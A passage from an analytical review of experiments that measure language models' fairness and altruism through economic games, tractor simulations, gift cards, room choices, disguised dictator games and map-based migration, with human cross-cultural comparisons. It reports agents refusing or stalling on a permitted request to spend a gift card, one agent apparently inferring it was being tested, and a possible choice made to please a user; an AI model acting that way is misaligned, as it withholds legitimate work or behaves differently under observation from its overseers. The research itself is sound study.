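Tedious work is therefore a plausible burden to use in a test of sacrifice. A plausible reward is a question that the model likes to answer. In another of their experiments, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had first let models write about anything they liked, and then composed questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model ranked these "leisure" questions highest. The gap between the most and least preferred types of question was typically large enough for a model to choose the preferred type 97 percent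 of the time, which is comparable to the capuchins' preference for grapes.

A capuchin will work for a grape, but a model may consistently choose one kind of task over another without doing anything extra to obtain it. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes they preferred, with no reliable effect. An automated process also produced the leisure questions, and models prefer well-written prompts in general, so they may choose these questions partly for their style.

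*Social Priors* adapts this forced choice to test whom a model would rather work for. The researchers took 30 creative tasks from an existing dataset and generated 30 tedious ones from templates. They described the tasks as work that a user needed, that a third party would use, that the model was doing for its own interest, or that nobody would read. For example, a model could sort a list that a user needs, write a story that nobody will read, or decline both. Each model made 2,272 comparisons, and the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

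A Bradley–Terry model, which works like the random-utility formula for two options with λ set to 1, gives the estimated utility for each beneficiary. The fit also adjusts for tedium and for any preference for the first option. The table gives the differences in utility for Qwen3-32B before and after training on documents that describe AI users as exploiting others. The percentages are the choice rates the formula gives when two tasks are equally tedious.

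| Comparison | Original model | After antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
| User over a third party | 1.57 (83%) | 0.15 (54%) |
| User over the model itself | 2.82 (94%) | 0.90 (71%) |
| User over nobody | 2.94 (95%) | 1.40 (80%) |

Subtracting these figures gives the original model's preference for working for itself over working for nobody as 2.94 − 2.82 = 0.12, which corresponds to a choice rate of 53 percent. Describing a task as being in the model's own interest therefore made almost no difference. Perhaps the model gives its own interest little weight, or the description offered it nothing that could count as an interest. In either case, an experimenter could not use such a description as the selfish option in a dictator game.

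The model's preference for third parties over itself is larger, at 2.82 − 1.57 = 1.25, or a choice rate of 78 percent. But this is weak evidence of altruism, because the model gives up very little by not working for itself. After antisocial training, the model's preference for users over third parties almost disappeared. This does not show that it became more interested in itself, because all four kinds of training in the study lowered the utility of every beneficiary, including the model, relative to declining both tasks.

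The choices were consistent in that none of the 20 sets of three options the researchers checked produced a cycle (preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X). The pattern was less clear in OLMo, the study's second model. The researchers also read each choice from the probabilities of the letters A and B. They had told the model that it must complete the task, but the measurement required only the first letter of its answer.

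An experimenter could also use the fit to estimate how much tedium the model accepts to help a user, by dividing the preference for helping by the penalty for tedium. Tedium is only present or absent in this design, so a useful estimate would need tasks of several lengths, like those of Wang and colleagues.

### Fuel for an animal's life

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will give up fuel to spare an animal while it pursues another goal. The model directs two tractors that carry corn to a barn. An autopilot steers and stops when something blocks the way. If the obstacle is an animal, the model can drive over it and lose nothing, swerve around it and use a little fuel, or leave the pasture and use more. Swerving usually takes 2 units from a tank that starts at about 200. The score depends on crops delivered and on teamwork, and the instructions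 do not mention animals.

The researchers wrote two briefings, one neutral and one moral. The moral briefing adds a third part to the score, whether the driver behaves as a moral agent, but doesn't define "moral". Nine models each worked 30 shifts under both briefings. The table shows how often they drove over an obstacle instead of avoiding it.

| Model | Animals, moral briefing | Hay bales, moral briefing | Animals, neutral briefing |
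|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

(Sonnet 5 did almost no reasoning in its neutral run, so Brazilek and colleagues leave it out of the comparison.)

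The rocks control for incompetence. Hitting one uses up 10 fuel and damages the tractor, and no model hit more than 1 percent of the rocks it met. A model that drove over a pig could therefore have avoided it, and understood the options well enough to avoid a loss to itself or its crew. The rocks serve part of the purpose of the capuchins' food test, because they show that the models' choices respond to a loss. They cannot show whether the fuel or the damage mattered more.

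Hay bales control for general caution. A model loses nothing by flattening a bale or an animal, so one that goes around animals but not bales is responding to the animal. Six models drove over bales at least 61 percentage points more often than over animals. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided both almost every time and treated them in much the same way in its messages to the crew. Its low kill rate is therefore poor evidence of concern for animals in particular.

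Another comparison suggests that some of the concern may be for the farmer. All nine models killed wild animals such as boars and opossums more often than farm animals such as pigs and sheep, by margins of 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models favoured neither kind, all nine would kill the same kind more often by chance about four times in a thousand. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because farm animals are worth more to the farm, but acknowledge that the models may regard some wild animals as pests. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters, but it took an average of three of the neighbour's five crops per shift. The moral briefing had no significant effect on how much the models took from the neighbour.

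The briefing changed how often the models killed animals far more than the price did. In each of the six reasoning models with usable runs under both briefings, the moral briefing lowered the kill rate by more than 60 percentage points. It had no significant effect on the two models without reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off under the moral briefing, Haiku 4.5's kill rate rose from 4.5 to 94.3 percent and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4 to 60.9 percent.

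Because morality was part of the score, a model might have spared animals in order to score well. The models' reasoning often did move from the morality criterion to the animal, by way of what a moral agent would do. To test whether the models had already assumed that animals counted toward the score, Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that they did. The two models' kill rates fell below 1 percent, from 19.0 and 7.5 percent in comparable runs. The models had evidently not been treating animals as certain to count, but the test does not show whether they spared animals for the animals' sake.

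The moral criterion was also easy to weaken. The briefing included four points about driving mechanics, left over from an earlier version of the game. Without them, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 17.8 to about 3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7 to about 4 percent. Gemini's rate stayed low when the researchers replaced the four points with irrelevant text of the same length, so the shorter briefing did not cause its drop.

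The researchers varied the fuel used by swerving from 1 to 8 to see how it affected behaviour. They stopped at 8 because hitting a rock uses 10 fuel, and if swerving used more than that, the model would save fuel by hitting the rock. Sonnet 5 killed 17 percent of the animals it met when swerving used 1 fuel and 38.7 percent when it used 8. Economists express such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in behaviour for a 1 percent change in price. Between 2 and 8 fuel, Sonnet 5's elasticity was about 0.5, so a 1 percent increase in the fuel used by swerving raised its kill rate by about half of 1 percent.

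Elasticities can mislead when the starting kill rate is very low, because a few extra deaths are then a large proportional increase. GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated elasticity was above 1, the highest of the six models tested, though the estimate was imprecise. But Terra spared about 95 percent of animals even at the highest price, and the share it spared fell by only 0.026 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. The effect of price on the kill rate was statistically significant in four of the six models. GPT-5 mini's kill rate barely changed, so it may have followed a rule about sparing animals instead of weighing their lives against fuel.

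Losing fuel by swerving also mattered less than it appeared to, because it did not reduce the harvest. Each tractor started with enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything, and none ever ran out. Terra spared nearly every animal and still delivered the most corn, 5.7 of its crew's 6 crops per shift. The models could not have known for certain that their fuel would last, so their choices still show how they respond to a stated loss of fuel. Driving over an animal is easier to interpret when swerving required no extra fuel, since saving fuel cannot explain it. About 22 percent of swerves required no extra fuel, and some models still drove over animals in those cases.

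### Five dollars

Money has an obvious advantage as a payoff because the recipient can spend it on anything it wants. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave each of eleven AI agents the details of a prepaid card with five dollars on it. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous research, but the card was real. They told each agent that the money was a thank-you gift it could use however it wanted on the internet, and asked the agent to spend it.

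None of the 11 agents bought anything for itself. Seven refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity: the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Médecins Sans Frontières.

The refusals are weak evidence of whether the agents valued money, because most of the stated reasons concerned the card. One agent advised the researchers to freeze it, another concluded that they were committing fraud, and a third cited a rule against entering card numbers on websites. Claude Code wrote that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases, but it was running in the folder that contained the draft paper and had worked out that it was in an experiment. An experimenter could separate caution about cards from indifference to money by putting the five dollars in a software account that the agent is authorised to use.

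The donations are just as hard to interpret. The researchers had not first checked whether the agents would spend money on themselves when they couldn't donate it, as Johnson and Obradovich did in their own study. If an agent has no use for five dollars, it loses nothing by giving them away. The researchers had also asked each agent to report how it spent the money and why, which indicated that someone would read the explanation.

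All three donors were OpenAI products, and two were the same ChatGPT agent, run once with its memory of the account holder turned on and once with it off. With memory, it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation and explained that a digital-rights charity suited the account holder, a cybersecurity researcher. Without memory, it chose Médecins Sans Frontières. The agent may have picked a recipient to please its user, but with only one trial of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. People also helped to complete at least two of the three donations. A person did the checkout for one and approved the final click for another.

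### Rooms, letters and coins

In the experiments with fuel and money, the researchers chose the payoff. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, instead first asked each model what it would like to talk about. They asked three Claude models three versions of this question, 100 times each, and collected the most common topics.

They then built a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters to the model, which replied to every letter it opened. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had requests for repetitive work and one had criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions so that a preference for room 2 would not be mistaken for a preference for a topic. Each session began with a tour that showed the model its options.

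Models explored the rooms under three conditions. In the first, rooms were free to enter. In the second, the model read four letters, received 200 coins and then had to pay to enter rooms: 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive work, and 2 for criticism. In the third, the model earned coins for entering rooms: 2 for its favourite topics and 20 for criticism. If a model says that it prefers a topic, goes to that room when entry is free and keeps going when it has to pay, the three measures agree. Tagliabue and Dung argue that such agreement is harder to dismiss than any single measure.

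Unlike most points in a payoff menu, the coins in the paid condition can be spent. The 200 coins buy 10 visits to the favourite room or 100 visits to the room with criticism, so their value depends on which rooms the model prefers to visit. In the condition where the model earns coins by visiting rooms, the coins are a convincing incentive only if the model can spend them. Otherwise, it might visit the criticism room only because it collects whatever an experimenter hands out.

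The environment contains only one agent, so it does not test fairness. An experimenter could add a second agent and let the first give up visits to its own favourite room so that the second could visit the room it likes best. The first agent would then be giving up something it had repeatedly chosen when alone, both in words and in movement.

### Whether a payoff can be the model's own

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still deny that any of the payoffs belonged to a model. The text tokens went towards someone else's use of the model, the fuel belonged to a farm, and the five dollars came from a research group that had asked for a report on how they were spent. A child who refuses four sweets goes home without them, but a model in HarvestBench that spends 2 fuel to spare a pig never experiences the shortage, because each decision goes to a new instance with no memory of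 earlier ones. On this view, the model is completing a story in which a driver makes the sacrifice.

A test in which the model chooses a task and then does it partly meets this objection, because the instance that chooses also does the work. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice has real consequences for the model and that the model knows this. But the only consequence is that the model produces one text instead of another. That can be better or worse for the model only if anything can be, and a choice between two tasks cannot settle whether anything can.

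The usual view is that a model's preferences can be measured without settling whether it experiences gains and losses. Economists define a preference by a pattern of choice, without asking how the chooser feels. Wang and colleagues use this definition and take no position on whether models have experiences. Tagliabue and Dung hope to measure welfare, but note that a reader who rejects the link between preferences and welfare can still treat their results as measures of behaviour. If a model regularly gives up 2 units of fuel to spare an animal but refuses to give up some larger amount, those choices help to predict what it would do in charge of a real tractor, whether or not it experiences losing fuel as a loss.

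The reply works for prediction, provided the trade-off is consistent. In HarvestBench, it was consistent only within a briefing. Gemini's kill rate under the full moral briefing was 38.7 percent at first and 39.4 percent six weeks later, but it fell to about 4 percent without the notes on driving. The exchange rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and it can predict behaviour only under the same instructions.

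The reply is weaker for comparisons with people. Alpha and beta measure concern for others in units of one's own payoff, while HarvestBench measures it in units of an assigned goal. An employee who spends the company's fuel to avoid hitting a deer has shown concern for the deer, but the company paid for the fuel. To compare a model with people on such a test, an experimenter should recruit people who are also spending an employer's fuel.

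## How much wording still decides the result

Brazilek and colleagues changed how often models killed animals by rewriting a briefing, without changing how much fuel swerving used. Wording can also affect the results of fairness tests, and researchers have tried to reduce this effect by removing language in stages. They can start with a game that a model will recognise from economics, then mask it by rewriting it as a different situation with the same payoffs. They can go further by giving the payoffs as bare formulas, using pictures, or letting the model act by moving around a map. At every stage, the language models tested so far have still received their instructions in words.

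### A game the model can recognise

The fullest evidence on wording comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026) by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford University. They tested ten open-weight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and AllenAI. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network so that anyone can run it. All ten models are older than today's leading systems.

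Each model chose what share of a pot to offer another player. Cook and colleagues call this a dictator game, but their version lets the other player accept or reject the offer. If the other player rejects it, the proposer keeps the whole pot and the other player gets nothing. A selfish proposer loses nothing from a rejection and so should offer zero, as in the ordinary dictator game. The game differs from the better-known ultimatum game only in what happens after a rejection, and a model that misses this detail will treat it as the ultimatum game.

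The researchers wrote the game from three perspectives. The model advised "Player A", played as Player A, or divided the pot with the user, who wrote that this pot "must be divided between us". The table gives the average offers implied by their regression estimates for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

| Model | Adviser to Player A | Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
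| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered close to half, while Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick offered almost nothing. Three models offered over 40 percentage points more as Player A than they recommended as adviser. But the adviser's prompt also included a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, so the two prompts differed in more than perspective. A model that follows this instruction will recommend a low offer, regardless of what it would offer as Player A.

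The other two versions contain no such reminder, so the difference between them is better evidence about perspective. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 28 points more as Player A than when dividing with the user, and Mistral Small 3.2 offered 22 points more. Maverick offered 18 points less. Perspective therefore affects offers, but no single correction would work for all models. The results for the two Mistral Small models also count against the idea that models are generous in order to please the user, because such models should offer most when the user is the recipient.

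OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving about half even when reminded to maximise points. Their concern for equality may have outweighed the instruction, or they may have misunderstood the game. One of Phi 4's rationales suggests a misunderstanding, because in it Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, which matters only in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it defended its low offers by writing that it was betting the other player would "accept something rather than nothing".

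As a sanity check, Cook and colleagues used the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot and Player B chooses which part to take. The models nearly always divided the pot about equally. However, an equal division is the best choice for a selfish player as well as a fair-minded one, and a model that answers "half" to any question about dividing money would also pass. A better check would be to ask what each player receives if Player B rejects the offer, a question like those Saponara and colleagues used to test comprehension.

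### The estimated penalties

Cook and colleagues fitted the offers with a random-utility model that includes the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, measuring payoffs as shares of the pot. They call the penalty for being ahead alpha and the penalty for being behind beta, which reverses the usual notation, and they print the estimates as natural logarithms. Maverick's printed alpha of −1.755 therefore means a small positive penalty of 0.17, not a taste for being ahead. For the other eight models with an estimate, the penalty for being ahead ranges from 1.48 for Phi 4 to 3.68 for OLMo 2. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero, which shows only that its penalty is below 0.5.

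Cook and colleagues conclude that every model with an estimate except Maverick is more averse to inequality than people are. They take their human benchmark from a 2022 version of the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, giving logarithms of −0.86 for alpha and −0.71 for beta, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. Cook and colleagues do not say whether they swapped alpha and beta to fit their own notation. With or without a swap, the figures do not match the averages that Fehr and Charness report from Nunnari and Pozzi, which are 0.326 for being ahead and 0.533 for being behind. The conclusion about being ahead holds either way, since even Phi 4's penalty is about three times the larger benchmark figure.

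The size of the penalties is harder to accept. All eight exceed the Fehr–Schmidt model's limit of 1, which implies that the AI models would throw away money to reduce a lead, but the experiment never gave them the chance to do so. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts an even split in this game for any penalty above 0.5, so the difference between 1.48 and 3.68 depends on how tightly the offers cluster around half and on the assumed form of the noise.

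The estimates also describe a model under a particular wording. With the published values for Mistral Small 3.1, the random-utility formula predicts an average offer of about 43 percent. That is close to the model's offers as Player A, but far above the 16 percent it offered the user and the 1 percent it recommended as adviser. Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because offers did not depend on the size of the pot. By that standard, an irrelevant change in perspective should not have changed the offers either.

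### The same payoffs in disguise

To steer the models away from familiar games, Cook and colleagues masked the dictator game in several ways. In the currency-trading mask, a trader holds a position worth, say, $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer accepts a 10 percent discount, the trader receives $90,000 and the buyer gains $10,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market rate for the full $100,000. A 10 percent discount therefore has the same effect on both parties as an offer of 10 percent of a pot.

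Under this mask, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. After examining the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the mask worked at least partly by making the models rely less on what they know of research on dictator and ultimatum games. But the mask also replaced the other player with an institution. People tend to give less to socially distant recipients, and the researchers designed the masks to increase in social distance. The offers might therefore have fallen because of who the recipient was, even if the mask did not change whether the models recognised the game.

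Another of their masks helps separate these explanations. A traveller back from Japan can exchange leftover yen at full value or sell it at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance who is moving there. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount here too, so their offers can fall to zero even when the recipient is a person. For the five other models with published estimates, making the recipient a best friend instead of an acquaintance changed the discount by at most about 2 percentage points, so social distance alone does not explain the drop well.

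The masks also changed the request, so the models may not have offered less because they no longer recognised the game. In the yen and currency-trading prompts, the user asks what "I" or "the trader" should choose, which makes the model an adviser. Both Llama 4 models had already recommended almost nothing as advisers in the unmasked game, so the switch to giving advice could explain why they offered less than in the version played with the user.

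The masks also changed ownership. Players in the original game divide a pot that neither owns, while the trader and the traveller already own the currency. Most people would not think it unfair to sell their own currency at the market rate, so they might also offer no discount. Cook and colleagues did not test the masks on people, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' discount of zero.

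The masks did not push every model towards selfishness. In two rent masks, a landlord can offer to cut a tenant's rent by some proportion, and a tenant who refuses has to find a replacement who pays full rent.

| Model | Unmasked, as adviser | Rent reduction (two versions) | Discount on yen for an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 22%, 6% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16%, 6% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26%, 28% | 13% |
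| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23%, 23% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13%, 12% | 0% |

Gemma 3, the most selfish model in the unmasked game, became more generous as a landlord. Phi 4 suggested giving away half the value of the yen, the same share as in the unmasked game, but only a small part of the rent. Many of the rent reductions are ones a real landlord might offer, so the models may have been drawing on information about real rents. One rent prompt has the tenant ask how large a reduction the landlord will offer. The answer is a forecast of someone else's behaviour, so it should not count as evidence of the model's own preference.

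A mask therefore replaces one set of social expectations with another. To find out which feature of a mask matters, an experimenter would have to change one at a time. For instance, a model could divide a pot with a bank, or divide a bag of yen that it and a friend had found together. If it offered the friend half of the found yen but no discount on its own yen, ownership would probably explain the difference.

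Descriptions of the player had less effect on most models than the masks did. Cook and colleagues gave eight models fictional personas with an age, an occupation and a home town. Differences between personas explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and no more than 6 percent in the other models'. Gemma 3 offered the user nothing without a persona and more with one.

The researchers also changed offers without changing the prompt. They ran models on pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in the network's internal activity, which they call a control vector. Adding this vector while a model played the ordinary game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half, although Gemma 3 needed an extreme setting. The experiment links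 offers to internal activity that also distinguishes those phrases, but it doesn't measure fairness independently of language, because the researchers used the phrases to find the vector.

### Payoffs as formulas

An experimenter can drop the story altogether and give the model a formula for its payoff. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, did this with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. With the bids written as x₁ and x₂, the first agent's payoff is:

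2 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

If both agents bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Neither can do better by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. Low bids are better for both, but each agent could gain by bidding slightly more than the other.

The agents' behaviour depended on how Yao and colleagues stated the objective. When they told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. When they asked for the highest total payoff over many rounds, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their opening moves. The agents cooperated after the researchers added a "Key Insight for Collaboration". In it, the researchers explained that everyone would earn more if they all lowered their bids, set low bids as the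 goal, and recommended punishing an opponent who took advantage.

In one round, an agent bid 0.1 and earned about 0.57, while its opponent bid 0.2 and earned about 1.13. The agent kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the opponent would probably match it and both would then earn 0.9. It also noted that 0.57 was more than it had earned at the start. Yao and colleagues regard fairness as central to such reasoning, and the agent did write about equalising profits. But it was also following the strategy in its instructions, and cooperation was the better plan for a selfish player with several rounds left.

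The payoff function they fitted to the agents supports the selfish reading. Its weight on the other agents' payoffs shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, whereas an agent that valued those payoffs for their own sake would still give them weight in the last round. But the function is partly based on the agents' written reasoning, so it doesn't measure choices alone.

Describing a game with formulas removes landlords, friends and currency traders, along with the expectations attached to them, but the wording of the objective can still influence the result. Telling a model to maximise its own points asks it to be selfish, while explaining the benefits of cooperation encourages it to cooperate. If the prompt gives no objective, the model has to infer what the numbers are for. The prompts also called the task a "Resource Allocation Game", which indicated, even without a story, that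 it was the kind of game economists study.

### Pictures

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so an experimenter could show them two piles of coins and ask them to choose between the piles without describing either. The picture studies so far have not done this. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) kept the rules of the game in text and added pictures unrelated to the payoffs.

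The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect. Ong reworded it to make it harder to recognise. Before choosing, the model saw a picture of either kindness or selfishness. He generated 30 pictures of each type and ran 200 rounds with each. The table shows how often the models defected.

| Model | After kind pictures | After selfish pictures |
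|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% |

Selfish pictures increased defection in every model except Llama 3.2, where the difference was negligible. For Pixtral, the presence of a picture mattered more than what it showed: it defected in 37 percent of rounds without a picture and in 63 percent after kind pictures. Pictures can therefore influence a model's choices, much as the word "share" does in a prompt, so experimenters who use them to avoid loaded words have to check that the pictures are not loaded too.

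Wording could still have a larger effect than the pictures. When Ong asked Qwen to reason step by step, Qwen's defection rate after kind pictures rose from 30 to 57 percent, and the gap in defection between kind and selfish pictures shrank from about 8 percentage points to 2.

Ong also showed the payoffs in a picture of a table, with some outcomes shaded green and others red, and reports that colour can influence choices as well. In one variant for Pixtral, he removed the written explanation of the payoffs, so the model had to read them from the picture, which is close to a payoff menu without words. He also wrote eight questions about the table to check whether the model could still read it when he hid parts of the image. Any picture-based test of fairness would need a similar check.

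*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) gives a reason to take such checks seriously. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one containing money. One agent knew which box held the money and had instructions either to help the other agent find the money or to mislead it. The agents could move, turn, look and make facial expressions, but they spoke only every third round. The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The study tested whether agents can act on what others believe. It did not measure fairness, because the researchers assigned each agent its attitude to the other.

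Most of the models gave no clear signals through their movements and gaze, and when one did, its partner did not reliably follow the signals. Several models tended to end up at the same box wherever the money was. A fairness test with pictures would therefore need to swap which side each option appears on, just as a test with a written menu needs to list the options in both orders.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the view of the room with a blank image for two of the models, MiniCPM and InternVL. Neither model's success rate changed much. MiniCPM's signals also stayed about the same, while InternVL's pointed more clearly in the right direction without the picture when the agents were cooperating. Both models apparently relied on language, but they may have had little need for the picture because each agent also received a text description of where everything was.

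To test whether a model uses a picture, a designer should therefore leave the payoffs out of the text and swap the two piles' payoffs in the picture. A model that chose the left pile because it held more coins for the other player should switch to the right pile after the swap. The designer can also show a blank picture. If the model still makes the same choices, it cannot be responding to the payoffs.

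### Moves on a map

Movement avoids the explicit question of how much to give. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose where to live in a city of nine neighbourhoods and inferred their concern for others from their moves. Each neighbourhood can hold 50 residents. A resident's reward rises as the neighbourhood fills, reaches 1 when it is half full and then falls:

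reward = 2 × density, up to a density of 0.5
reward = 1.5 − density, above 0.5

The reward falls more slowly above the best density than below it, so a slightly crowded neighbourhood gives a higher reward than a slightly empty one. The total reward is highest when every neighbourhood has 25 residents, but agents can get stuck in a less even arrangement because none of them gains by moving to an emptier area.

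Li and colleagues count a move as altruistic if it raises the total reward and leaves the agent no better off, and as egoistic if it lowers the total reward and leaves the agent no worse off. The table shows the results for agents that could not message one another.

| Model | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Final total as share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% | 100% |
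| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 93% |

Li and colleagues divide the models into "altruistic optimizers" (Gemini and the two DeepSeek models) and "adaptive egoists" (the other three). Qwen does not fit the second label well, because it made no egoistic moves. A third of its moves lowered both its own reward and the total, probably because it miscalculated. Gemini's percentages may come from very few moves, since 7 moves out of 13 would give its 53.8 percent.

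One DeepSeek-R1 agent moved from a neighbourhood with 26 residents to one with 23. Its own reward fell from 0.98 to 0.96. The 25 residents it left behind each gained 0.02, and the 23 it joined each gained 0.04, so the others gained 1.42 in total. An agent would make this move if it gave the others' rewards a weight of more than 0.02 / 1.42, or about 1.4 percent of the weight on its own. An o1-mini agent made the reverse kind of move, gaining 0.02 while the others lost 1.42, and wrote that it valued its personal satisfaction. (It put the fall in the total at 1.44, when the correct figure was 1.40.)

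In these cases, R1's move shows that it gave some weight to the group, but a nearly selfish agent could have made the same move. The o1-mini move is stronger evidence, because an agent that accepts such a large loss to others for so small a gain can hardly be giving them any weight. Tests that require larger sacrifices would show how much the altruistic models care about others. The percentages of altruistic moves do not show this, because they also include moves that left the agent's own reward unchanged.

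The map was a text list of the nine neighbourhoods and their populations. The prompt explained a "SELF-reward" and a "Collective reward", so it named the conflict that the moves were supposed to reveal. A model could treat the collective reward as the score in a mathematical puzzle and solve it without particular concern for the other residents.

Li and colleagues varied the prompt to see whether their two groups of models were stable. In one version, they did not mention that other residents were also deciding where to live. In another, they asked agents to think about how their moves would affect other people's decisions. Gemini and the DeepSeek models reached the best possible total in every version. But when o1-mini was asked to think longer-term about others, its egoistic moves fell from 14.5 percent to zero, and its total rose from 86 to 94 percent of the best possible.

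Letting the agents write on a public message board also changed their moves. Qwen's altruistic moves rose from zero to 22.7 percent, but its egoistic moves also rose, from zero to 14.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1's altruistic moves fell from 31.2 to 6.2 percent. Messages between agents add wording that the experimenter doesn't write.

### What each step removes

These tests can be ranked only roughly by how much language they use, because removing one kind of language sometimes leaves more of another. The migration prompt, for example, contains more verbal explanation than a menu of two pairs of numbers.

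| Form of the test | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable game | The need to describe one's own values | The familiar rules, the player's role and the expectation of sharing |
| Masked game | The familiar description | The customs of the new situation, such as normal rents and market prices |
| Formulas | The story and its characters | The stated objective |
| Pictures | The written payoffs, if the model has to read them from the image | The written rules, and suggestions in the picture |
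| Moves on a map | The request to name a division | The written account of who gains from each move |

A result is more convincing if it holds across several forms of a test, because each form leaves a different source of influence in place. If a model gave up the same amount to help another player in a masked game, a bare menu and a picture whose payoffs it could demonstrably read, neither market customs nor a particular picture could explain all three choices. None of these studies tested the same models with equivalent payoffs in all three forms. Such agreement would be informative, because masks and perspectives alone changed the offers of several models in the Federal Reserve study by tens of percentage points. The experimenter would also have to repeat the forms in more than one language.

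Even perfect agreement would not remove the model's verbal training. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so a picture of two piles of coins still reaches a network that learned from human writing. The InternVL and larger Qwen models in Yan and colleagues' study are built on the same language model. An agent that moves between neighbourhoods has likewise been trained on writing about sharing, crowding and the common good.

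## How culture enters the tests and the answers

People from different societies may see the coins in a wordless picture as a windfall, a gift that has to be repaid or something like a hunter's catch, and each interpretation suggests a different way to divide them. Experiments with people show fairly clearly that wordless tests are not culturally neutral. Whose culture a language model's choices resemble is a separate question, and the evidence on it is weaker, because a model may choose differently in Punjabi than in English for reasons unrelated to culture.

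### The same game in fifteen societies

Most players in economics experiments used to be university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on ultimatum games that 12 field researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players divided a sum worth a day or two's wages, and most did not know who their partner was. The researchers excluded anyone who did not seem to understand the rules.

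Average offers in industrial societies are typically close to 44 percent. In these societies they ranged from 26 to 58 percent.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camp) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (big camp) | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |
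| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | not comparable |

(The researchers added low offers of their own to the Lamelara games.)

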